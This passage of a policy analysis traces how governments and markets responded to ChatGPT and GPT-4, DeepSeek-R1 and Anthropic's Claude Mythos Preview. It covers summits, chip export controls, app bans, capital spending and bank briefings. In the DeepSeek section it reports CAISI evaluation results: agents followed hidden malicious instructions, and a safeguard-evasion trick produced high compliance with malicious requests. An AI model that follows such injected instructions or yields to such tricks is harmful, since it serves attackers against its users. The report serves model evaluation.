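On the day Biden signed the order, the G7 group of rich democracies published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. G7 leaders had begun the work at their Hiroshima summit in May. Under the code, companies should assess risks before and after release, report on their models' abilities and limits, and invest in security. According to Anthropic, the code built on the companies' promises to the White House. Like those promises, it carried no penalties.

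### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

The UK's AI Security Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had the quite different purpose of helping Britain build and adopt safe AI models of its own. Ministers first announced the taskforce on 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4's release. In a paper published on 29 March, the government promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI, with no new regulator and no immediate legislation. On 24 April, it gave the taskforce an initial £100 million.

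Over the following weeks the government became much more worried. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Six days later, the three executives and hundreds of researchers signed a short statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and later that month he put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of the taskforce. In April Hogarth had published an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". Under him, the taskforce concentrated on testing models built by others.

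Officials from 28 countries, including China, met AI executives and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which states that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that their developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They also agreed to support an international scientific assessment of AI risks.

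On the second day, a smaller group made the more practical promise. Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies, but not China, agreed that governments should help test new models for risks to national security, safety and society, both before and after release. The pledge was not legally binding and did not say how much access testers would get. The companies had published their safety policies for the summit. TIME reported that many of these fell short of best practices the UK government had set out beforehand, and that none of the companies would let testers check their training data.

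At the summit, Britain turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and promised to fund it at its 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. Anthropic called it the first significant government initiative for evaluating frontier models, and wrote that the institute's experts were already testing models privately, including Anthropic's. The company had an interest in praising a regime it could join voluntarily. But the testing had started before the pledge, which is better evidence of a working arrangement than the pledge itself. The United States announced its own institute, within NIST, the same week.

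### How the money moved

Investors acted before governments did. On 23 January 2023, 54 days after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, which news reports put at $10 billion. As with government acts, some of this was coming anyway, since Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 and the press had reported talks about more money in October 2022, the month before the release.

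On 7 February, Microsoft added an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. The next day, journalists spotted a factual error in an advertisement for Bard, Google's competing chatbot, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 7.7%, cutting its value by about $100 billion. The S&P 500 fell 1.1% that day. If we assume for illustration that Alphabet's shares usually moved about as much as the market, the abnormal return was roughly −6.6%. Investors were probably reassessing whether Google could protect its search business, since an error about a telescope could hardly explain so large a fall. But we can't tell from the price alone how much of the fall came from that fear and how much from the embarrassment.

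For a broader measure, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, examined which US companies' workers did tasks that ChatGPT might help with or replace. They used an OpenAI model to judge 19,265 descriptions of job tasks, counting a task as exposed if such tools could at least halve the time it took with no loss of quality. They then used millions of online employee profiles to estimate how much of each listed company's workforce did exposed tasks.

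The researchers sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and tracked a hypothetical portfolio that bought the most exposed fifth and bet against the least exposed. Market-wide movements largely cancel out in such a portfolio, so its return mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, it earned about 0.44% a day, according to *AI and Finance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). That compounds to about 4.5% over ten trading days, close to the 5% in the paper's revised abstract. The cumulative return exceeded 9% by the end of March 2023, but GPT-4 had also been released by then.

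Two weeks is a long window for an event study, and this one included important news about US interest rates. The exposed companies tended to have high share prices relative to their assets, and such shares often react strongly to interest rates. Eisfeldt and colleagues found a gap of similar size when they compared companies within the same industry, which makes interest rates a less likely explanation. Italy's ban provides a partial check because it took ChatGPT away. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) describes a study that found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did worse during the ban than less exposed ones.

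Governments spent money too. In 2023 even Britain, the country that emphasised AI safety the most, promised about thirteen times as much for computing as for the taskforce that became its testing institute. Ministers promised £1.3 billion for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and a shared computing resource for researchers, compared with £100 million for the taskforce.

### Was it ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the people warning about them?

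Politicians talked about AI much more after ChatGPT's release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a 74% increase. Members of the US Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose even faster, from 18 to 131, and was still 102 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Attention had been growing since 2017, so ChatGPT does not account for the whole increase, but the sevenfold rise in witnesses in a single year is hard to explain without it.

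Those counts cannot separate the effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4, since both affected 2023. Very little of the government action that spring was due to GPT-4, although the timing suggests a link. Governments took no major formal action for 120 days after ChatGPT's release, and then Italy, China and Britain all acted within 41 days of GPT-4's. Italy acted after a data leak. China was dealing with chatbots from its own companies and already had related rules to build on. Britain had announced its taskforce the day before GPT-4 came out. Governments also needed a few months to put their responses in writing, and GPT-4 appeared at about the time they finished.

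GPT-4 probably mattered more for what came later. It showed that AI was still advancing quickly, which made warnings about even more powerful models easier to believe. Regulators could deal with ChatGPT's privacy notice without the Bletchley summit or the American reporting duty, which both concerned models more powerful than those on the market.

No government adopted the six-month pause that the March open letter called for. But the letter also called for official tracking of highly capable models and large computing clusters, and seven months later Executive Order 14110 required reports on both. The White House may not have taken the idea from the letter, because researchers had been proposing to regulate AI through computing power for years. That history fits Kingdon's account of people waiting with ready-made solutions. The extinction statement of 30 May looks more influential, particularly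 in Britain, since the heads of the companies concerned had signed it and Sunak announced his summit eight days later. But he had met three of them before the statement appeared, so private persuasion may have mattered as much.

Companies lobbied both for and against regulation. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate committee that the government license the most powerful models. About a week later he said that OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat. The two positions are compatible, because a licence for future models would have had little effect on OpenAI in 2023, whereas the European rules would apply to products it was already selling. The resulting measures mostly fit the companies' preferences, with the EU's rules as the main exception. The American and G7 promises were voluntary, and so was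 the testing at Bletchley.

### What survived to 2026

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order's reporting requirement had barely started to work. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed rules for regular reports in September 2024 but never finalised them. The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and still relies on voluntary agreements.

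The EU's duties for general-purpose models and China's measures, which are still officially "interim", are binding and in force. The EU and China had both been working on AI regulation before ChatGPT. The voluntary measures have had mixed results. Since 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow the G7 code through a system run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The scientific assessment that countries agreed to at Bletchley has become the International AI Safety Report. The summits continued, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration in Paris in February 2025.

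Britain's testing institute also survived a change of government in July 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) records, however, that the incoming Labour government cancelled the more expensive computing projects, worth £1.3 billion, in August 2024, saying its predecessor had not properly funded them. Ministers revived the Edinburgh supercomputer in June 2025, with up to £750 million.

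## DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: a market fall, device bans and more spending

DeepSeek, a subsidiary of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released an early version of o1, the best-known model of this kind, only four months before. R1 is also an open-weight model, so anyone could download its weights for free, run the model on their own computers and adapt it, whereas OpenAI kept o1's weights to itself.

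On mathematics and programming the two models were about level, according to DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek tested R1 itself and copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, so the comparison is rough. It had some outside support by 24 January, when R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers. R1 was also far cheaper to use, at $2.19 per million output tokens compared with $60 for o1.

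R1's low cost surprised investors more than it surprised specialists. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that better algorithms had been cutting the computing needed for a given level of performance each year to about a third of the previous year's amount. Somebody was going to produce a model like R1 at about that price. The paper argues that the real surprise was that a Chinese laboratory did it, with a technical team trained almost entirely in China.

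### What the $5.6 million covered

Many commentators reported that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million. That figure came from a paper about another model, V3, which DeepSeek had published in December 2024 and later trained further to make R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation:

$$2.788 \text{ million GPU-hours} \times \$2 \text{ per hour} = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

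A GPU is the type of chip used to train AI models, and $2 was an assumed rental price. The figure covered V3's final training run, including a small amount of work to lengthen the texts it could handle and to tune its answers. It left out earlier research and experiments, as the report stated, and also salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

The extra training that turned V3 into R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same price. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek disclosed this only in September 2025. So "under $6 million" is about right for the final runs of both models together, but a poor guide to what a competitor would have to spend. High-Flyer had spent about $180 million on two data centres by mid-2022. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, put the two companies' total spending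 on servers at $1.63 billion, though the hedge fund presumably used some of those servers for its own work.

DeepSeek's gain in efficiency was still real. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1, an open-weight Meta model that performed no better and took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3. The gap looks much larger in dollars. Taboga cites an estimate of $170 million for Llama's computing, thirty times DeepSeek's figure, but that works out at about $5.50 per GPU-hour, compared with the $2 used in DeepSeek's figure.

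V3 needed less computation partly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$ gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A regulator relying on computation alone would have missed the Chinese model that most alarmed markets, although the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

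### The fall came a week late

Investors could have read about V3's cost in December and about R1's abilities on 20 January, but according to Taboga, prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model had circulated. Over that weekend, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Few officials seem to have reacted sooner than investors did, although the US Navy told its personnel on 24 January not to use DeepSeek.

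On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, fell 17.0%. The company lost roughly $590 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then (*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky*). An index of semiconductor shares fell 9.1% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Shares in Meta, which buys many chips but doesn't sell them, rose 1.9%.

If Nvidia usually moved twice as much as the market, its abnormal return was −17% − (−3%) = −14%, or a loss of about $490 billion. The abnormal loss was probably larger, because Nvidia made up about a fifteenth of the S&P 500 by value and its own fall caused more than one percentage point of the index's 1.5% decline.

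In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) used an event study to examine which American companies gained. Zhao counted references to generative AI in earnings calls during 2023 and 2024, and classed 733 companies as exposed because they had mentioned it. The main sample excluded companies that sell AI models or the hardware for them. Zhao measured returns from 21 to 28 January, adjusting for the market's movement and for the usual differences in returns between large and small companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

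The exposed companies gained 1.2% relative to the others, worth about $200 billion in total. Companies that supplied AI models or hardware had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. The gains did not reverse over the following month. They were larger among companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect, which makes sense if investors valued a cheap model that a company could run on its own computers. The window also included Trump's first week in office and many earnings reports, but the result held in a three-day window ending on 28 January, and a similar test using references to tariffs found no such effect. The headlines about Nvidia covered only the losses, but investors seem to have expected R1 to move profits from AI's suppliers to its users.

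Many on Wall Street thought the fall was excessive, as Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported the next day. Nvidia's shares were back above their pre-fall price on 18 February, according to The Japan Times (2025). They dropped again that spring and then closed at a record $154.31 in late June, as Leswing, in *Nvidia shares hit record*, reports. In October, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, according to Kahn (2025), in *AI bubble talk grips the market. The C-suite?*

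### Did cheaper models cut spending?

Investors feared that if developers could train a good model for a few million dollars, they would buy fewer chips. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *AI stock rout* doubted this because demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. The big technology companies soon showed that they were not cutting back.

| Company | First plan for 2025 | Plan for 2025 by that autumn | Plan for 2026, as of October 2026 |
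|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $75 billion | $91–93 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Amazon | about $100 billion | $125 billion | $220 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | $70–72 billion | $135–145 billion |

These are plans for capital spending, most of it on data centres and chips. Meta published its first plan for 2025 on 24 January, the last trading day before the fall, and did not cut it afterwards. Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs in the first week of February, when their managers already knew about R1. Invezz reports that Alphabet raised its plan three times during the year.

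These companies and Microsoft, which plans to spend $170 billion in 2026, expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion this year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. Analysts had repeatedly underestimated the growth. In January 2026, they expected AI capital spending to rise 34% that year (Fortune, 2026), but the four companies' current plans imply a rise of nearly 80%. By the end of October, investors feared that the companies were spending too much, the opposite of their worry in January 2025, and *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links a fall in technology shares to this fear.

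Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Taboga sees this happening in AI. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, but use of those models still grew almost fortyfold. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

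None of this proves that R1 increased spending. Microsoft had announced plans to spend $80 billion in its 2025 financial year before R1 appeared, and on 21 January OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme. Even the best evidence of a direct effect is limited. CSIS notes that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips from Amazon jumped after R1's release, as customers rushed to run DeepSeek's models. R1 clearly didn't cause the spending cut investors feared, but most of the increase would probably have happened without it.

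### Two readings of the chip controls

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and R1 started an argument about whether the controls were working. Rush Doshi, a China specialist quoted in Froman's *DeepSeek* (2025), described two camps. One thought the controls had failed because DeepSeek had either obtained restricted chips or learned to manage without them. The other suspected that DeepSeek relied on chips it could not admit to having, and expected the controls to matter more as AI needed more computing power.

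R1 is good evidence that chip controls cannot stop a capable Chinese company from building a model near the frontier. Some critics go further, such as the law professor Angela Zhang, who argued that US limits on chip access had pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient. CSIS replies that every leading AI company was already trying to become more efficient to save money. DeepSeek's bandwidth-saving methods do seem to reflect the chips it had, so the limits may explain the type of innovation better than the amount.

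The case that the controls work slowly depends on a flaw in the 2022 rules, which covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections but almost the same processing power. Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023, when the United States closed the gap, and chips bought before then remain useful for years. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, so their success is weak evidence about the effect of the tighter rules that followed.

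DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After R1's release, DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users for a time, most likely because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. It is unclear whether the company also got smuggled chips. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that it had acquired "large volumes" of H100s after the export controls began, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News.

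Much of the disagreement comes from judging the controls against different goals. They did not stop DeepSeek from building an excellent model, but they may still have kept China further behind than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), the US testing body CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The gap may have been smaller for R1, which appeared less than seven weeks after the full version of o1. But DeepSeek's own tests made V4 look only two months behind, and a similar bias could have made R1 look closer to o1 than it was.

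### Washington tightens the controls, then loosens them

On the day of the market fall, Trump told House Republicans in Florida that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call" for American industry. He also called cheaper AI a positive development because companies could get the same results for less money. He proposed no rule or programme in response.

On 29 January, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on competition with China, asked the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to consider restricting the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China after the United States banned the H800. The H20 is weak at training models but good at running them, and reasoning models need a lot of computing to run because they generate a lot of text before answering.

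On 9 April 2025, 72 days after the market fall, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell H20s to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. R1 probably helped bring about this restriction, but Biden's officials had already considered restricting the H20, and Trump had ordered a general review of export controls on 20 January, before anyone in Washington was talking about R1. The government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

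The restriction lasted about three months. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to negotiations over Chinese rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. Officials also argued that selling second-rate American chips would keep Chinese developers from switching to Huawei's. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

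Trump went further in December 2025 and said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. In principle, Chinese companies could then buy a better American chip than when R1 came out, although Beijing was discouraging them from buying Nvidia's chips. The brief tightening of controls fits the alarm over R1, but trade negotiations had more influence on the later policy. Loosening the controls before their full effect could appear made it harder to test the theory that they work slowly. All these rules concerned chips, and Washington first used export controls to take an American company's models offline in June 2026.

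### Banning the app but not the model

Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on 31 January 2025. In early February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. They feared that the app could pass federal employees' data to the Chinese government. The bill closely resembled a 2022 law that removed TikTok, another Chinese-owned app, from federal devices. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025, but included a narrower ban covering the Defense Department in that December's annual defence law.

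Other governments acted just as quickly.

| Place | Date in 2025 | Restriction | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | Privacy regulator bars DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy | DeepSeek's answers about how it used personal data were inadequate |
| Taiwan | 31 January, widened on 3 February | Public bodies may not use it | Data could leak or pass to China |
| Australia | 4 February | Federal agencies must remove it from their systems and devices | Unacceptable security risk |
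| South Korea | 15 February | Regulator suspends new downloads, after several ministries had blocked the app | Failure to comply with privacy law |

All four governments acted within 26 days of R1's release, so R1 was very likely the cause. They all used powers they already had. Since 2019, Taiwan had barred public bodies from using technology that endangered information security, and Australia had removed TikTok from government devices in 2023. Italy's Garante relied on the same privacy law it had used to ban ChatGPT.

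DeepSeek told Italy's regulator, the Garante, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, whereas OpenAI had negotiated with the Garante in 2023. In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to local law. The regulator there found that the company had sent users' prompts to a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, without consent. DeepSeek changed its practices, and downloads resumed in South Korea on 28 April.

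Governments cited data and national security as the reasons for these restrictions, not what the model could do. The restrictions dealt with a real problem, but they covered only DeepSeek's app and its servers in China, and they could not remove R1's weights from the internet. By the end of January, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own cloud services, where companies could use it without sending data to DeepSeek. A government worried about an open-weight model's abilities has little it can restrict after the release, because copies exist on computers all over the world.

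CAISI eventually tested the models themselves. It published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, eight months after R1's release, because Trump's AI Action Plan of July had told it to examine Chinese frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 tests:

- In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best.
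- One American model cost 35% less, on average, than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
- When testers hid malicious instructions in a task, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on American frontier models.
- With a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
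- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The security results are the most useful part of the evaluation because they gave companies a concrete reason to be careful with models they were already downloading. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The evaluation also served a political purpose, with Lutnick announcing that "American AI dominates". The finding on cost did not last. The following spring, CAISI tested V4 Pro and, to its credit, reported that the model was cheaper than the most comparable American one on five of seven tests.

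### The Paris pledges and a new name for AISI

Two weeks after the market fall, governments and companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, mostly private money for data centres. The United Arab Emirates had promised €30–50 billion of it, and the Canadian investor Brookfield €20 billion. On the second day, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models.

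R1 suggested that latecomers could still compete, which may have made these announcements more ambitious or at least easier to defend, but the evidence that it caused them is weak. France had been due to host the summit since 2023, and investors can't have negotiated projects worth tens of billions in two weeks. Macron compared the French total with Stargate, which is a better match in size and purpose. The Commission's plan also enlarged an existing programme. Von der Leyen had promised "AI factories", smaller centres built around public supercomputers, in July 2024, and the EU had chosen the first seven sites that December. About €150 billion of the €200 billion was to come from companies.

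Quartz lists South Korea's decision that month to buy 10,000 GPUs for public use among the spending plans that followed R1, but Seoul had already announced a national AI computing centre in September 2024. Still, none of these governments saw a supposedly cheap Chinese model as a reason to buy fewer chips.

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Three days later, on 14 February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team working with the interior ministry on criminal uses of AI.

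R1 had little to do with the new name. Kyle presented it as part of the government's existing plans for economic growth and national security, and in January ministers had already adopted an AI strategy that was mainly about growth. A wish to please the Trump administration more plausibly influenced the timing, since Vance's speech showed how unwelcome the word "safety" had become in Washington. Much of the institute's work stayed the same. It had been testing models for cyber, chemical and biological risks since its first year, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

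### How China embraced and supervised DeepSeek

The Chinese government took an interest in DeepSeek before foreign markets did. On 20 January, the day of R1's release, Liang attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business leaders for comments on the government's annual report. On 17 February he was among the technology executives who met President Xi Jinping. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi at the meeting that he was less worried than before about China's shortage of advanced chips.

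Local governments, state-owned companies and private companies quickly installed DeepSeek's models. Zhao used two official websites for investors' questions to ask listed Chinese companies about their plans. Of the 925 that answered, 23.2% were already using DeepSeek and another 31.6% planned to. The true figures were probably lower, because companies had good reason to sound enthusiastic when answering investors publicly.

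Official support for DeepSeek came with supervision. China's 2023 rules for generative AI already required its public service to reflect "core socialist values", which helps explain CAISI's results on party narratives. Like American officials worried about Chinese access to American technology, Chinese officials now had secrets to protect. In March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States.

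Chinese officials had also encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's processors, the Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources. Repeated technical problems reportedly forced the company to return to Nvidia's processors for training and delayed the new model. If the sources were right, Ren's optimism in February was premature, and at least part of the delay came from Beijing's own attempt to escape the American controls.

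## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: private warnings to banks and an executive order

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model for a few weeks and found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to those who could fix them), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

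Anthropic described a few of the flaws after the software's maintainers had fixed them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had reached five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

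The model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) explains. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. Engineers with no security training could ask the model for a way into a system in the evening and find a working attack the next morning. Other developers were also improving their models' coding and were likely to reach the same point soon, so withholding Mythos could only delay the spread of this ability. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, said Mythos was ahead of the curve but not a "special model".

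Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems, and so could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Repairing the flaws took longer than finding them, and by Anthropic's account, software makers had at first fixed less than 1% of those Mythos had found.

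### What officials knew before 7 April

The public got its first hint of the model on 27 March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing a powerful new model, based on company data left in an unsecured store. Some officials probably knew already. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* said the company had briefed senior officials across the US government "prior to any external release". Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so if the spokesperson counted their access as a release, the first briefings took place in March at the latest.

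The Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical industries, received the briefings. The briefings also seem to have changed the mind of Vice President JD Vance, who had championed AI deregulation. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* says he became increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos.

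About a week before the announcement, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. They asked how secure AI models were and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026). The details come from unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC.

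Bessent met bank chiefs on 7 April, but Washington's reaction was slower than that date suggests because the private briefings had come earlier.

### The meeting at the Treasury

Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of five of the largest American banks: Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Jane Fraser of Citigroup, David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley and Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, although JPMorgan was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners. The others were in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, an industry group. OODA Loop, citing CNBC, says they were called to the Treasury around the time of a dinner early that week.

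Little is known about what Bessent and Powell told the bank CEOs. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the purpose was to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on Fox News that the two men "went through the cyber risks", according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The German news site heise online, citing Bloomberg, reports that the government also asked banks to use Mythos to search for vulnerabilities.

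The meeting was probably held at the Treasury, though reports disagree. Bloomberg and Reuters place it there, and Hassett said on the record that Bessent had brought the bankers "over to the Treasury". American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* places it at the White House, with Anthropic executives present. It is less clear whether anyone from Anthropic attended, since Bloomberg and Reuters don't mention the company among those present.

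Bessent later said that the press had "overdramatized" the meeting. In an interview on 13 April, published as Semafor's *Bessent* (2026), he said that the chief executives happened to be in town and it was convenient to bring them in. This explains the timing, but hardly explains why the Fed chair attended, which some of Bloomberg's sources took as a sign of concern about the whole financial system. A Treasury secretary also has good reason to sound calm about banks, since alarm among depositors can itself do damage.

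Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which presented the restriction as the company's own decision and tied any wider release of such models to better safeguards. There may have been a private understanding, or Hassett may have been taking credit for a decision the company had already made.

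Ovais Rehman Shah writes in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* that the meeting produced "no rules, no written record, and no public statement". The claim about public statements is slightly too strong, because a Treasury spokesperson confirmed on 10 April that the meeting had taken place, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*. But neither the Treasury nor the Fed published what the banks had heard or what they were supposed to do about it.

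The lack of minutes from the meeting could matter in court if one of the five banks suffers a serious attack. Shareholders might argue that its directors ignored a warning sign, investors that it failed to disclose a material risk, and consumer regulators that its security was unreasonable given what its chief executive knew. Shah wants regulators to adopt a standard procedure for such meetings. Meanwhile, one private consultant told banks to document a board response immediately. Sullivan & Cromwell recommended measures it admitted were not new: faster patching, closer checks on software suppliers, tighter access controls and better detection of intruders.

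Bessent took a larger part in AI policy after financial institutions warned that advanced models could expose the systems they use to send each other money, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). The most important of these systems is Fedwire, run by the Federal Reserve. In the first quarter of 2026 it carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion, and private alternatives could not handle all of that traffic. Banks had been raising similar concerns for years, and Mythos made them more urgent.

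In public, the bank chiefs were relaxed. Dimon told analysts the following week that banks were "rather well-protected", and Pick said "AI is our friend", according to American Banker's *'AI is our friend'*. Pick also revealed that Morgan Stanley was using Mythos. A spokesperson said the bank did not belong to Anthropic's group of more than 40 organisations, so outsiders evidently could not tell from the announcement who had the model.

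### Wanting a blacklisted company's model

On 27 February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company refuses to let customers use its models for mass surveillance or to develop fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes". In March, the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to remove its software from their work for the armed forces. Anthropic sued. In the week of the Mythos announcement, an appeals court declined to suspend the designation for the time being, but the company could still do business with the rest of the government while the case continued.

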